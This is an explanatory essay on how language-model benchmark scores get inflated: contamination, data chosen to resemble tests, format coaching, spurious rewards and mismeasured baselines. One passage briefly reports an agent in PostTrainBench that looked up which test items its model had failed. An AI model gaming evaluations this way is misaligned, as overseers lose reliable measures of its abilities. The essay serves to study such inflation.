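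Olmo 3 improved on mysteries it hadn't seen, which memorized answers can't explain. Schaeffer's models, which were tiny and had seen verbatim copies of the test problems, gained nothing on altered ones. Olmo 3 was already fairly capable and trained on reasoning written out by a stronger model, so it may have learned how to solve this kind of mystery, much as a student learns from practice questions.

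Spiesberger and colleagues call the gain shallow because accuracy on another detective benchmark stayed at about 28%. That is weak evidence, since guessing yields about 24% there and the benchmark may have been too hard for the model. Their other results are mixed. Semantic duplicates of ZebraLogic puzzles barely helped, and one version lowered scores. Duplicates of MBPP exercises raised accuracy on HumanEval, a different programming benchmark, from 55% to 67%, which looks like real learning.

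The researchers also tried a more realistic rate, estimated from MBPP, of four duplicates per test item in every 10,000 training examples. In three models, this raised accuracy on unseen mysteries by 10 to 11 percentage points compared with clean training. But they duplicated 125 mysteries at once, so 5% of the training examples were murder mysteries, and they had found no natural duplicates of MuSR in Olmo 3's data. The experiment therefore shows that near-copies can inflate a score considerably, but it doesn't measure how much they have inflated any published score.

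### The retirement of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 problems that users reported in 12 public Python projects, according to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*. A model receives the report and the code as it stood before the repair, and must change the code so that hidden tests pass. OpenAI published the benchmark in August 2024, and it became a standard measure of programming ability. In February 2026 the company stopped reporting scores on it and advised other developers to do the same.

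OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons, the first of which is that some problems are faulty. Engineers reviewed 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model hadn't solved consistently in 64 attempts and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Some tests checked for details that the problem description didn't mention. In one case, the tests called a new function by a specific name, so a correct fix that used another name would fail.

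The second reason is contamination. OpenAI used GPT-5 to question three models from different companies over up to 15 turns, to test how much of each problem they had memorized. GPT-5 had the solutions, and another model checked that it hadn't revealed too much. All three models could reproduce the original repair or specific wording from the description for some problems. The projects are public and programmers discuss them widely, so this could happen without anyone intending to train on the test.

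The two defects make each other worse. When a test requires an unstated detail, a competent programmer will usually fail it and a model that remembers the published fix will usually pass. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In its written reasoning for one of them, the model recalled a setting introduced in a later version of the software. The tests required that setting, but the description didn't spell it out.

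OpenAI didn't estimate how many points contamination adds to a score, and a model that can recite some repairs may still solve most problems by working them out. But the faulty problems alone left the benchmark of little use for comparing the strongest models. The audit implies that at least 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark, are faulty, so a model without inside knowledge could score at most about 84%. The best published score had already reached 80.9%, which left little room for gains from better programming alone.

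### Can scrambled questions expose contamination?

Outsiders usually can't search a model's training data, so some researchers look for signs of contamination in the model's answers. In *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education*, Yiliang Song and colleagues use "routers", which read a question and pass on a version of it, and a "worker", which answers using only those versions. The same model fills both roles. In the clean condition, one router passes on the question as fully as it can. In the noisy conditions, one to nine routers each delete part of the question, rewrite it and add irrelevant material.

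Song and colleagues reason that damaged questions shouldn't beat intact ones. Their premise is that, without contamination,

expected noisy accuracy ≤ expected clean accuracy + ε,

where ε is a small allowance for routers that happen to preserve different parts of the question. If noisy scores regularly exceed the clean score, they infer that the fragments have combined into cues that revive memories of the test.

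They tried this on 12 models with 100 multiple-choice questions from an unnamed public benchmark. Of the 108 noisy scores, 62 were above the model's clean score, 38 were below and 8 were equal. With eight routers, 10 of the 12 models beat their clean score. Yet across all comparisons, noise turned 1,196 wrong answers into right ones and 1,251 right answers into wrong ones, a slight loss overall. That total includes eight settings in which a model got all 100 questions wrong, which suggests a technical failure, since even guessing would get some right. Without those settings, noise raised scores by about two points on average.

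A hundred questions are too few to establish most of the individual gains. Only 10 of the 62 are significant at the 5% level in a sign test, which compares the number of answers that improved with the number that got worse. Four of those 10 belong to Qwen3.5-35B, whose clean score of 16 is below the 25 expected from guessing on four-option questions and may reflect a malfunction. Each model's nine noisy scores are also compared with the same clean run, so an unluckily low clean run could by itself explain why Qwen3-Next-80B beat its clean score in all nine settings, by one to seven questions.

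Some of the gains are probably real, but contamination isn't the only possible cause. Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2025), in *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs*, gave models each question twice. When the models answered without reasoning step by step, repetition significantly improved accuracy in 47 of 70 comparisons and significantly reduced it in none. Language models process text from left to right, so they process the beginning of a question without access to its end. When they reach the second copy, they can use the whole question to process every part of it. Adding full stops to make the prompt equally long didn't help.

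Repetition even helped on a task the researchers had invented, picking the 25th name from a list of 50. One model's accuracy rose from 21% to 97%, and memories of a leaked test are very unlikely to explain that. The premise of the router audit is that accuracy depends on how much useful information and how much noise the worker receives, but a second copy raises accuracy without adding information.

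With several routers, the worker likewise sees several versions of each question, while in the clean condition it sees only one. Repetition could therefore explain why noisy scores tended to improve as the number of routers grew. It could also explain some of the differences between models, since *mmPISA-bench* (2026) found that repetition helped a GPT model but not Claude Haiku. It can't explain gains with a single noisy router, but in that setting more answers got worse (150) than improved (112).

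Two further experiments could separate the explanations. One would give the worker several faithful copies of each question, to measure the effect of repetition without any damage. The other would repeat the audit with questions written after the models' training ended, which no model could have seen. If noisy scores still beat clean ones on those questions, contamination can't be the cause.

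## Reallocation and alignment: choosing training data to resemble the benchmark

A developer can keep every test question out of the training data and still choose that data with the test in mind. The developer only needs to know which subjects the benchmark covers, what its questions look like and where the last model lost points. This is the counterpart of reallocation in schools, and it raises the same question Koretz asks there about what got less emphasis.

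Developers do some of this when they set the data mix, the share of training text that comes from each kind of source. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes how Meta chose the mix for its open models. The team trained several small models on a candidate mix, used them to predict how a large model would perform, and repeated this for other mixes. They then trained a larger model on the best candidate and checked it on several key benchmarks. About half of the final mix was general knowledge, a quarter was mathematics and reasoning, 17% was code and 8% was multilingual text. Meta also cut back subjects that are plentiful on the web, such as arts and entertainment. If the key benchmarks had included more questions about films, Meta might well have chosen a different mix, though this one may reflect a sensible view of what a model should know.

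Filtering can also make training data resemble a benchmark. The popular filter DCLM-Baseline keeps web pages that resemble two hand-picked collections, one of them plain-language explanations from a Reddit forum. According to *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (Mizrahi et al., 2025), its makers chose those collections by trying out candidates and testing the resulting models on benchmarks. Mizrahi and colleagues argue that every filter has a target, because nobody can rank a proof, a poem and a news story by quality without knowing what the text is for. They therefore built a filter that explicitly targets benchmarks.

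### Ranking web pages by their likeness to test questions

Their method is benchmark-targeted ranking, or BETR. In the main experiment, the targets were ten common benchmarks, among them MMLU, HellaSwag and the trivia quiz TriviaQA. The researchers used questions from the benchmarks' training sets and kept the test questions for evaluation. One of their two pools of web text held 24 trillion tokens, far too many to compare with every question, so they worked from a sample:

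1. They drew 10 million documents and turned each one, along with each of more than 14,000 benchmark questions, into an embedding.
2. For each question, they ranked all 10 million documents by similarity. A document's score was its best rank for any question, so a page very close to one question beat a page fairly close to many.
3. They trained a small, fast classifier to tell the top 10% of documents from the rest.
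4. They ran the classifier over the whole pool and kept the highest-scoring 10% of the tokens for training.

To reach the top 10%, a document had to be among the 200 or so nearest to at least one question. Most of these documents were still far from being copies. Their similarity to the nearest question was only about 0.5, on a scale where identical texts score 1.

Leaked test questions don't explain the results either. The researchers removed text that shared long runs of words with the tests, and skipping that step changed the average score by only 0.2 points. Word matching misses paraphrases. But when the researchers used the test questions themselves as targets, which should have drawn in more near-copies, the average was 62.4%, compared with 62.3% when they used the training questions.

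To measure the benefit, Mizrahi and colleagues trained more than 500 models and fitted curves that predict accuracy from the amount of computation. They report the result as a compute multiplier, where a multiplier of 2 means reaching the same score with half the computation. Compared with DCLM-Baseline, the multiplier was 1.8 on one pool and 2.5 on the other. Compared with unfiltered text, it was 4.7 on both, but it differed a lot between benchmarks. It was 10.4 for ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, and 1.8 for WinoGrande, which tests whether a model can work out what a pronoun refers to. The researchers suggest that matching works best when the relevant information is in particular documents, as facts are, and less well when almost any text teaches the skill.

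### What happened to the other benchmarks

The researchers also targeted each of the ten benchmarks separately and tested every model on all ten. These models had 7 billion weights and trained on 140 billion tokens. The table gives some of the scores as percentages.

| Benchmark targeted | HellaSwag | MMLU | TriviaQA | Average of all ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 61.5 | 28.7 | 15.6 | 54.1 |
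| MMLU | 50.8 | 53.0 | 25.3 | 56.9 |
| TriviaQA | 50.4 | 42.2 | 48.8 | 58.7 |
| All ten | 59.9 | 48.9 | 40.4 | 62.3 |

Data chosen for HellaSwag gave the best HellaSwag score but left the model's MMLU score barely above the 25% expected from guessing. Five of the ten single-benchmark selections had a lower average score than unfiltered text, which averaged 56.0%. But scores on related benchmarks rose together. For example, data chosen for ARC-Easy also produced good scores on SciQ, another set of science questions.

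Targeting all ten at once avoids most of these losses within the ten, which makes Koretz's question harder to answer. The researchers therefore used 39 other benchmarks as a kind of audit test. With 1.4 trillion training tokens, the model trained for the ten scored 66.5% on them, compared with 64.8% for the model trained on DCLM-Baseline. On the other 39, it scored 44.2%, compared with 46.3% for the DCLM-Baseline model.

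Targeting the ten benchmarks raised their average score by 1.7 points but lowered the equally weighted average over all 49 by about 1.3 points. Someone who saw only the ten scores would conclude that the model had improved. The ten cover world knowledge, common sense and language understanding, and many developers treat benchmarks like these as a measure of general ability.

However, the loss is measured against DCLM-Baseline, a filter that was itself tuned against benchmarks, and the 39 benchmarks come from DCLM's own evaluation suite. The comparison may therefore overstate the loss from the ten-benchmark selection relative to data chosen with no benchmark in mind.

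Broader targets did better. When the researchers targeted the 39 benchmarks and tested on the ten, the model scored 65.0%, the same as DCLM-Baseline. Scores on the ten changed little with up to about five target benchmarks, then rose steadily as more were added. However, HellaSwag fell from 60.5% with unfiltered text to 58.3%, and PIQA, a test of physical common sense, fell from 80.7% to 79.4%. Both drops recurred in the second pool, so they are probably not due to chance.

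Later work on targeted selection doesn't always include untargeted skills in its headline results. *Target-Oriented Pretraining Data Selection via Neuron-Activated Graph* (2026), which uses BETR as a baseline, reports an average gain of 4.9% over random selection, measured on the benchmarks it targets. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) gives a more informative comparison, using a model with 3.3 billion weights trained on data selected for either a group of three benchmarks or a separate group of seven. Data selected for the three lowered scores on the seven by about 1.7 points relative to random selection. This is a real loss, since a random sample favours no benchmark. However, data selected for the seven helped the three about as much as data selected for the three did. An untargeted skill can thus suffer or benefit, depending on which skill the developer targets.

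### Benchmark training sets at the end of pretraining

Many benchmarks come with a training set, and training on that set is the obvious way to prepare. Developers can do this during annealing, the last part of pretraining, when they make gradually smaller adjustments to the weights and often switch to a small amount of carefully chosen data.

In 2024 Meta tried this by training Llama 3 models on the training sets of GSM8K and MATH. The model with 8 billion weights improved by 24.0% on GSM8K's validation questions and by 6.4% on MATH's. The gains for the model with 405 billion weights were negligible. Meta concluded that its largest model reasons well enough without practice on the specific tasks. A large model that already answers most questions correctly also has less room to improve, which may account for part of the difference, especially on the easier GSM8K.

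Meta left benchmark training sets out of the annealing data for the released models so that their scores would reflect how well they handle tasks they hadn't practised. It still annealed on extra mathematics and code, after finding that this raised scores on key benchmarks. The experiment with the GSM8K and MATH training sets measured gains on those two benchmarks only, so it doesn't show whether the smaller model got worse at anything else.

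*Learning What to Predict* (2026) did look for such losses. The researchers steered the continued pretraining of several models with feedback from GSM8K and then tested them on MMLU. Scores hardly changed for the models with 4 and 7 billion weights but fell for the smallest, which had half a billion.

### Practice for diagnosed weaknesses

*TRACE* (Kang, Suresh and colleagues, 2026) automatically identifies abilities that an AI agent seems to lack before setting it training exercises. An agent is a model that carries out tasks over many steps by using software tools. The agent first attempts a set of tasks, then a second model compares its successes with its failures and lists abilities that seem to be missing. An ability stays on the list only if its absence affects at least 10% of the failed attempts and is at least 20 percentage points more common in failures than in successes. This rules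 out habits that look bad but don't affect the outcome.

For each remaining weakness, a model then writes a program that generates practice tasks and checks the answers. One weakness was stopping early, as when a customer asked the agent to cancel two reservations and change a third, and it cancelled one and said goodbye. Another was cancelling a flight without checking whether the airline's rules allowed it. Reinforcement learning on the practice tasks trains a separate adapter, a small set of extra weights, for each weakness. A small component then learns which adapter to use for each token.

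On τ²-Bench, a benchmark of customer service tasks, the method raised the pass rate of a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters from 32.9% to 48.2%. Reinforcement learning directly on the benchmark's environment reached only 37.8%. On SWE-bench Verified, the same model's score rose from 26% to 41%.

The two results differ in how much the researchers used the test. For SWE-bench Verified, both the diagnosis and the practice tasks came from SWE-smith, a separate collection of programming problems, so nobody needed to look at the test. For τ²-Bench, the diagnosis relied on the agent's failed attempts at the benchmark itself. The practice tasks were new, but tailoring them this way required access to the test. The method was therefore similar to what one agent in *PostTrainBench* did when it looked up which items its model had failed.

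Kang and colleagues also ran a kind of audit test, trying the agent trained for τ²-Bench on ToolSandBox, a different benchmark of tool use, without retraining it. Its average score for partial success rose from 0.411 to 0.482, about half the gain from training for ToolSandBox directly. But it completed only 20 of the 129 tasks perfectly, compared with 19 before, whereas direct training brought the number to 26. Some of the skill carried over, though seldom enough to finish a task that the model would otherwise have failed. The researchers didn't measure whether the agent lost unrelated skills. The original weights stay frozen, so a user can recover the old model by switching the adapters off, but doing so also gives up the higher score.

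### Is a token budget like a school timetable?

When a training run has a fixed number of tokens, using more of one kind of data means using less of another, just as a student who spends an hour on algebra has an hour less for geometry. For example, Meta judged a new data set by giving it 30% of the tokens in a short annealing run, which left 70% for the usual mix.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Advancement or Acceleration?*, compared ways of dividing a fixed budget among seven sources of text. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. Compared with equal shares, a method called DoGE improved perplexity on books from 39.6 to 35.5 but worsened it on program code from 5.2 to 6.7 and on Wikipedia from 20.0 to 23.9. Four other methods also improved perplexity on some sources and worsened it on others. None of the five clearly beat equal shares on average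 perplexity across the seven sources, where the results ranged from 19.7 to 20.2.

The researchers go on to ask whether such gains last. They distinguish advancement, where better data improves the best result a model can reach, from acceleration, where it only gets the model there sooner. Suppose the test weights source k by ŵₖ, so that the quantity to minimize is

total loss = Σₖ ŵₖ × (loss on source k).

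Matching the training mix to the test's weights can bring a lasting gain if the two differ. If they already match, changing the mix can speed up learning but can't improve the final result. Koretz's inflation formula depends on the gap between a test's weights and the weights behind people's conclusions about the whole domain. In the simplified model that Wang and colleagues analyse, the best mix for the test's weights is not the best for the weights behind those conclusions, and extra data doesn't remove the conflict.

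That model is a very simple network, however, and it can't satisfy the rules of two sources at once, so it has to compromise between them. A larger network may have room for both. This would fit the results on size. GSM8K feedback lowered the MMLU score only in the smallest model, and the best setting for BETR also became less selective as computation increased. With 10²⁰ arithmetic operations, keeping the top 3% of the text worked best, and with 10²³ the best share was about 30%. Mizrahi and colleagues fit the percentage to keep as

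F = 4 × 10⁻⁵ × C^0.25,

where C is the number of operations. At the 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations that Meta planned for its largest Llama 3 model, the formula gives 99%, or almost no filtering. That is far beyond the range of their experiments, and they warn that the curve may bend before then. Still, the trend suggests that narrow data is mainly a small model's remedy.

Skills also overlap in ways that lessons in a timetable often don't. *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance* (Haupt, Hartenstein and colleagues, 2026) describes this with a model borrowed from economics. A developer divides effort among training activities to raise a benchmark score, which weights the items by a list of numbers v. The improvement is M × v, where M is a table whose entry for two items is large when the same activities improve both. If a benchmark tests only item 1, the change in an untested item 2 is the entry of M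 that links them. That entry is positive if the items share useful activities, zero if they have nothing in common, and negative if what helps one harms the other. In a school timetable, it tends to be negative. Language models show both signs. Data chosen for ARC-Easy helped with other science questions, while data chosen for HellaSwag sharply lowered MMLU scores.

A developer can also reduce the trade-off by using more computation, but only until suitable text runs out. The top 10% of the smaller BETR pool contains 630 billion tokens, far fewer than the 15 trillion or more that current developers often use, so a developer who filters this strictly would have to repeat text to train at that scale.

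Repetition may do less lasting damage than a loss of variety. In *Benchmark Shadows*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2026) narrowed the data for the first half of a small model's training and restored normal data for the second half. In one version, they kept a tenth of the documents and repeated them ten times. In another, they had a language model rewrite everything in more common words and standard forms. They then measured a statistic that they take as a sign of healthy weights. The model trained on repeated text recovered completely by this measure, while the one trained on rewritten text ended slightly below normal (77.2% of its weight matrices were in the healthy range, against 78.6%). This is a hint at most, because the difference is small and concerns the model's weights rather than its abilities.

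### Resemblance can be a poor guide

Harada, Yamauchi and colleagues (2025), in *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments*, found almost no tendency for training data more similar to the benchmarks to bring larger gains. They fine-tuned 12 base models, most with 7 to 9 billion weights, on ten data sets, producing more than 1,000 models. The correlation between a data set's similarity to the benchmarks and the average gain was 0.112, statistically indistinguishable from zero. Even taken at face value, it would account for only about 1% of the variation. How easily the base model could already predict the training text was a better guide to the gain, and more predictable text usually brought larger gains.

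Closely matched training data still had benefits in the same experiments. Mathematics data raised scores on GSM8K and MATH, and programming data helped with programming. FLAN, a collection of older language tasks, lowered most scores but not the one on NaturalQuestions, whose training questions it includes. These effects may not show up in an overall measure of similarity.

The BETR experiments suggest a reason. The average score was 62.2% when Mizrahi and colleagues matched web pages to individual questions, 59.5% when they first averaged each benchmark's questions into a single target, and 58.3% when they used one target for all the benchmarks together. Harada and colleagues scored the similarity of whole data sets, which discards much the same detail about individual questions. The two studies also differ in scale. Most of the fine-tuning runs used only 1,000 examples, while BETR selected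 billions of tokens for pretraining.

An auditor can't work out how far a score is inflated by measuring how much the training data resembles the test. Even the overlap between two training sets is a poor guide to how similarly the resulting models will perform. The BETR selection for the 39 benchmarks shared only 32% of its documents with DCLM-Baseline, yet models trained on the two scored almost equally on both groups of benchmarks. The same selection shared 47% of its documents with the selection for the ten benchmarks, but the models trained on those two had different strengths.

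### Starting from a stated goal

In curricular alignment, the developer decides what to train on from a list of skills the model needs, rather than from the benchmark, as in reallocation. A company that wants a model for customer service might list skills such as finding the right record, checking the rules before acting and finishing every part of a request. One team writes training tasks from this list, and another team, working separately, writes a benchmark from it. The training tasks and the benchmark will resemble each other because both follow the list.

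One way to tell them apart is to ask whether the developer would change the training data if someone replaced the benchmark. A developer who follows the benchmark would change the data to suit the new one, but a developer who follows the list would not.

A company that follows a list of skills when choosing training data can still inflate its benchmark scores, for the same reason that Koretz objects to curricular alignment in schools. If the list has twenty skills and the benchmark tests eight, the scores don't measure the other twelve, and staff under pressure to show progress will work on the eight that are tested.

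The model in Haupt and colleagues gives each item a weight v in the benchmark and a weight w for how much society values it. But the developer's best choice of effort depends only on the benchmark weights, on what each activity achieves and on what it costs. A stated goal therefore changes what a score-seeking developer does only to the extent that someone builds it into the benchmark.

Developers who sincerely pursue a goal can also drift toward the benchmarks, because they need some way to measure their progress. *Pushing on Multilingual Reasoning Models with Language-Mixed Chain-of-Thought* (2025) describes refining a training set by repeatedly retraining models and checking them on chosen benchmarks, and argues that the work couldn't have been guided without some such measure. The models improved on both these benchmarks and others held back from the process, so much of the gain was probably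 real. The gain was larger on the benchmarks used to refine the data, but part of the difference is explained by the held-back benchmarks being harder.

A score can mislead even if the developer covers the whole list, because the reader may care about something else. Haupt and colleagues compared OLMES, a collection of widely used benchmarks, with a survey of 1,500 workers about what they would like AI to do in their jobs. A language model judged which work activities each question called for. Few questions involved the activities that workers most wanted AI to improve, and the mathematics benchmarks matched workers' wishes especially poorly. The researchers acknowledge that these wishes are only one measure of what matters. But an employer who shares them would learn little from a higher score on OLMES, even if the developer had trained faithfully towards the goals behind it.

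## Coaching: teaching the answer format

A developer can raise a benchmark score without changing the mix of subjects, by teaching a model how to answer. Training examples can teach it where to put the final answer, when to stop, or how to pick a letter from a list. Koretz calls this coaching, and two hypothetical models show how it can make a score more or less accurate.

If a model knows the answers to 60% of a benchmark's questions but writes half of its replies in a format the scoring program can't read, it scores 30%, assuming the formatting errors are unrelated to which answers it knows. Practice with the required format then raises its score to 60%. The new score accurately measures what the model knows, although the practice taught it nothing about the subject.

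The second model is like the pupil whose coach taught elimination. It can answer 40% of a set of four-option questions without guessing and picks at random on the rest, so it scores 40 + 60/4 = 55%. Training teaches it to rule out two wrong options on each remaining question, using clues such as their length or style. Its score rises to 40 + 60/2 = 70%, but it can still answer only 40% of the questions without guessing.

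The usual correction for guessing, which is (score − 25) / 75 with four options, doesn't account for this. It gives the right figure of 40% before the training but 60% afterwards, because it is accurate only if the model guesses at random when it doesn't know the answer.

### Answering without the question

A preference for certain letters is the simplest counterpart of a test-taking trick. A model may favour A whatever the options contain, and *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) notes that results can depend on the order of the options. If each letter is correct equally often, a model that picks A whenever it is unsure does as well as one that guesses at random. The bias lowers its score only where it overrides something the model knows, and training that removes the bias corrects the score. But if A were the right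 answer to 40% of the questions, a model that always picked A when unsure would get 40% of those guesses right. It could learn that habit from practice questions with the same imbalance, which would inflate its score.

Models can also find clues in the options themselves. Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024), in *Artifacts or Abduction*, gave four models the options from three benchmarks without the questions, along with a few solved examples in the same form. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark, the models did significantly better than always choosing the most common letter. The largest gain was 33 percentage points, by Llama 2 on HellaSwag, where it chose the right ending 58.5% of the time without being given the scene. People wrote HellaSwag's correct endings and a language model wrote the wrong ones, so differences in style may reveal the answer.

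Balepur and colleagues checked whether the models had memorized the tests. In one version, they restored the question but put the correct answer in all four positions, so only a model that remembered the letter could do well. None of the models did much better than the baseline. The researchers also had Llama 2 guess the missing question from the options and then answer its own question. They examined 43 ARC science questions where the model chose the right option this way and one of the options answered the invented question. In 42% of these cases, the invented question meant the same as the original. Reconstructing a question takes some knowledge of the subject, so a correct choice made without seeing the question can reflect that knowledge.

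Those models had only a few examples. To find out how much training could add, Chandak and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, a small open model from Alibaba, to pick the right answer from the options alone. They then tested it on items it hadn't trained on.

| Benchmark | Score from guessing | Score without the question |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 25% | 39% |
| MMLU-Pro | 10% | 41% |
| TruthfulQA v2 | 50% | 83% |
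| HellaSwag | 25% | 87% |
| GoldenSwag | 25% | 93% |

Attempts to improve a benchmark can make the problem worse. MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU with ten options instead of four. GPT-4 Turbo wrote many of the extra options, and the trained model beats guessing by more than twice the margin it does on MMLU. Other researchers selected GoldenSwag, a subset of HellaSwag, to reduce such flaws. The selection works against models that only receive the options in a prompt, but not against a model that has trained on them.

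Before fine-tuning, the same Qwen model scored 23% on MMLU-Pro without seeing the questions. The 18 points it gained are a fairly pure case of harmful coaching, since the training data contained no questions. But the gain doesn't measure how much ordinary MMLU-Pro scores are inflated, because a model that sees the question may not use these clues, and on many items it would know the answer anyway.

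### What changes when the options are gone

A more direct check is to ask the same questions with and without options. Chandak and colleagues did this with Qwen2.5-7B on the hardest problems in MATH, which exist in both forms. The model scored much higher on multiple choice than on written answers. Question-by-question agreement between the two formats was only 0.26, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. In 85% of the disagreements, the model picked the right option but couldn't produce the right answer without options.

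Testers adopted multiple choice because written answers are harder to score. Chandak and colleagues gave a second model the reference answer and asked it whether the written answer matched. Even a model with 1.7 billion weights reached an agreement of 0.97 with a rule-based check of the mathematics. On other benchmarks, switching from options to written answers changed the ranking of several models, so the effect of the format doesn't cancel out when people compare models.

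*Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters* (2025) tested 27 models on 15 benchmarks and varied when the models saw the answer options. When they saw the options only after reasoning, their multiple-choice scores remained a good guide to how well they did without options. Large models that could see the options while reasoning did significantly better on multiple choice than in free text. They were using information in the options, much as pupils do when they eliminate wrong answers.

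### One problem about a sail

Reinforcement learning on checkable answers can teach format even when nobody intends it to. The checking program has to find the final answer before it can compare it with the answer key. In mathematics, it usually searches for a typesetting command that draws a box around the answer, so a model gets the reward only if its answer is correct and boxed.

In a common version of the method, called GRPO, the model writes several answers to each problem and the program gives each one a reward of 1 or 0. Training then makes an answer more or less likely according to

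(its reward − the group's average reward) / the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

If two of eight answers are right, those two become more likely and the other six less likely. If all eight earn the same reward, the model learns nothing from them.

This can take just one problem. In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small base model specialized in mathematics, on a single problem over and over. With their best choice of problem, its score on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems from MATH, rose from 36.0% to 73.6%. Training on 1,209 problems produced the same score.

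Another problem worked almost as well. The task is to find the wind speed that puts a given pressure on a sail, and the last step is to take the cube root of 2,048, which is about 12.7. The untrained model already gave 12.7 in most of its attempts. The official answer, 12.8, is slightly wrong. Training on this problem nevertheless raised the MATH-500 score to 72.8%, and it is hard to see how the model could have learned that much mathematics from a problem it could already nearly solve.

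To measure how much of the gain came from format, Wang and colleagues repeated the training on the sail problem but rewarded any answer the program could read, right or wrong. The model reached 65.4% on MATH-500, so format alone produced 29.4 of the 36.8 points gained, or 80%. Across six mathematics benchmarks, it produced two thirds of the average gain.

Unlike the first invented model, whose correct answers were unreadable, the base model had few correct answers that the official scoring missed. Only about 60% of its replies contained a box, so Wang and colleagues had another language model look for correct answers anywhere in the replies. It credited the base model with 35.8%, practically the same as the official score. In one published example, the base model copied out the problem and then repeated the word "Highlight" without solving it. Rewarding readable answers probably taught the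 model to finish its solutions, which it could often do correctly once it tried.

A good prompt can produce much of the same improvement as training. On the larger Qwen2.5-Math-7B, putting the sail problem in the prompt as an example raised the MATH-500 score from 51.0% to 75.4% without any training. Training on the problem instead raised it to 79.2%. Most of the ability was already in the base model, but the ordinary test had not elicited it.

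The effect was much weaker for a model from another family. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct rose from 40.8% to 45.8% after training on the sail problem, though training on all 1,209 problems did no better. *One Sample to Rule Them All* (2026) reports that training on one well-chosen mathematics problem also improved results in physics, chemistry and biology. This breadth does not by itself show better reasoning, because a model that learns to finish its answers would also improve in every subject. A problem designed to combine several subjects and skills worked better than natural problems, which is stronger evidence of better reasoning because all of these problems could teach the format.

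### Rewards for random and wrong answers

If training mostly brings out what a model can already do, the reward may not need to be correct. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with five different rewards. The model scored 49.4% on MATH-500 before training.

| What earned a reward | Gain on MATH-500, in points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The answer the untrained model gave most often | 27.1 |
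| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Nothing in particular (each reply had a 50% chance) | 21.4 |
| Any answer in a box | 13.8 |

Random rewards carry no information about mathematics, yet they produced almost three quarters of the gain that correct rewards did. They also did better than rewards for putting the answer in a box, so learning that format can't be the whole explanation.

Shao and colleagues point to this model's habit of reasoning in Python code that it cannot run. Before training, 65% of its answers contained such code, and 60.9% of those were correct, compared with 28.0% of the others. With any of the uninformative or wrong rewards, the share with code rose to about 90% or more. If the accuracy of each kind of answer had stayed the same, a rise to 90% would have added about 8 points to overall accuracy, and a rise to 100% only 11.5. The rest of the gain under random rewards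 must come from something else, such as higher accuracy within each kind of answer.

A random reward can strengthen a habit because GRPO can favour behaviour that is already common. Shao and colleagues show that clipping, which limits how far a single update can change the model, can cause this bias. Oertell, Zhan and colleagues found a similar bias in a toy problem with two equally good actions. GRPO drifted towards whichever action was more likely at the start, while a simpler standard method did not.

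The results depended heavily on the model. In Shao and colleagues' experiments, wrong-answer rewards also helped general-purpose Qwen2.5 models, but Llama and OLMo models mostly stayed the same or got worse under random and wrong rewards. One possible reason is contamination, since training might help Qwen recall solutions it has already seen. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this research, reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of MATH-500 problems when given the first 60% of each, whereas Llama-3.1-8B could complete 3.8%. The gains from random rewards also largely vanished on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition held after the models' training data ended. Correct rewards had a clear advantage there, and the others changed the score by between −0.4 and 4.5 points.

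Training may raise scores through recall on some tests and through learning the format on others. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) found signs of memorization on MATH-500 but not on LiveMathBench, where the gains were small. The model improved on the same LiveMathBench questions whether the rewards were correct, wrong or random, which suggests that it had adapted to the format.

The dispute isn't settled, and random rewards may also improve models outside the Qwen family. *Checking the Checkers* describes one study that found gains in other families and argued that the clipping bias is too weak to explain them. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained two versions of the same OLMo 2 model, saved at different stages of its earlier training, on identical replies with identical random rewards. The outcomes differed, so what a model has already learned matters even within one family.

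### Did the models really start so low?

A gain depends on the starting score as much as on the final one. In a 2025 essay, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven widely read papers on reinforcement learning, including those on random rewards and on a single example. In most of them, the reported score for the untrained model was well below the official figure or the score from standardized tests. In several, the trained model did worse than the untrained model did when properly tested. The essay lists poor prompts, unsuitable settings and errors in reading the answers among the likely causes.

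In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) measured Qwen2.5-Math-7B at 64.3% on MATH-500, whereas Shao and colleagues started from a baseline of 49.4%. Against the higher baseline, the model rewarded for boxing its answers did not improve, since it finished at 63.2%. The gain from random rewards shrinks from 21.4 points to 6.5, and the gain from correct rewards shrinks from 29.1 to 14.2.

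These comparisons may understate the gain from training because they take the base model's score from one test set-up and the trained model's score from another. The better set-up might also have raised the trained model's score. A fair comparison tests both models in the same set-up. Hochlehnert and colleagues did this for three published models trained from Qwen2.5-Math-7B by reinforcement learning. The three models scored between 76.5% and 79.4%, or 12 to 15 points above the base model, though Qwen's own instruction-tuned version scored 82.9%. On AIME 2025, none of the three clearly improved on the base model.

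Even when two models take the same test, the scoring program can favour the trained one by expecting that model's answer format. In *Same Answer, New Box*, Lyu (2026) scored the same replies with different programs. The replies came from four pairs of models, each a base model and the same model after reinforcement learning on mathematics. All the models had about 7 billion weights. Three pairs came from the Qwen family, and two of those shared a base model. The questions came from MMLU, MMLU-Pro and ARC-Challenge, multiple-choice tests outside the training domain. The average gain was 22.5 points with scoring programs from public code, most of which looked first for a boxed answer. It was 4.0 points with a program that accepted a clearly stated answer anywhere in the reply. So 82% of the apparent gain came from a change in where the models wrote their answers.

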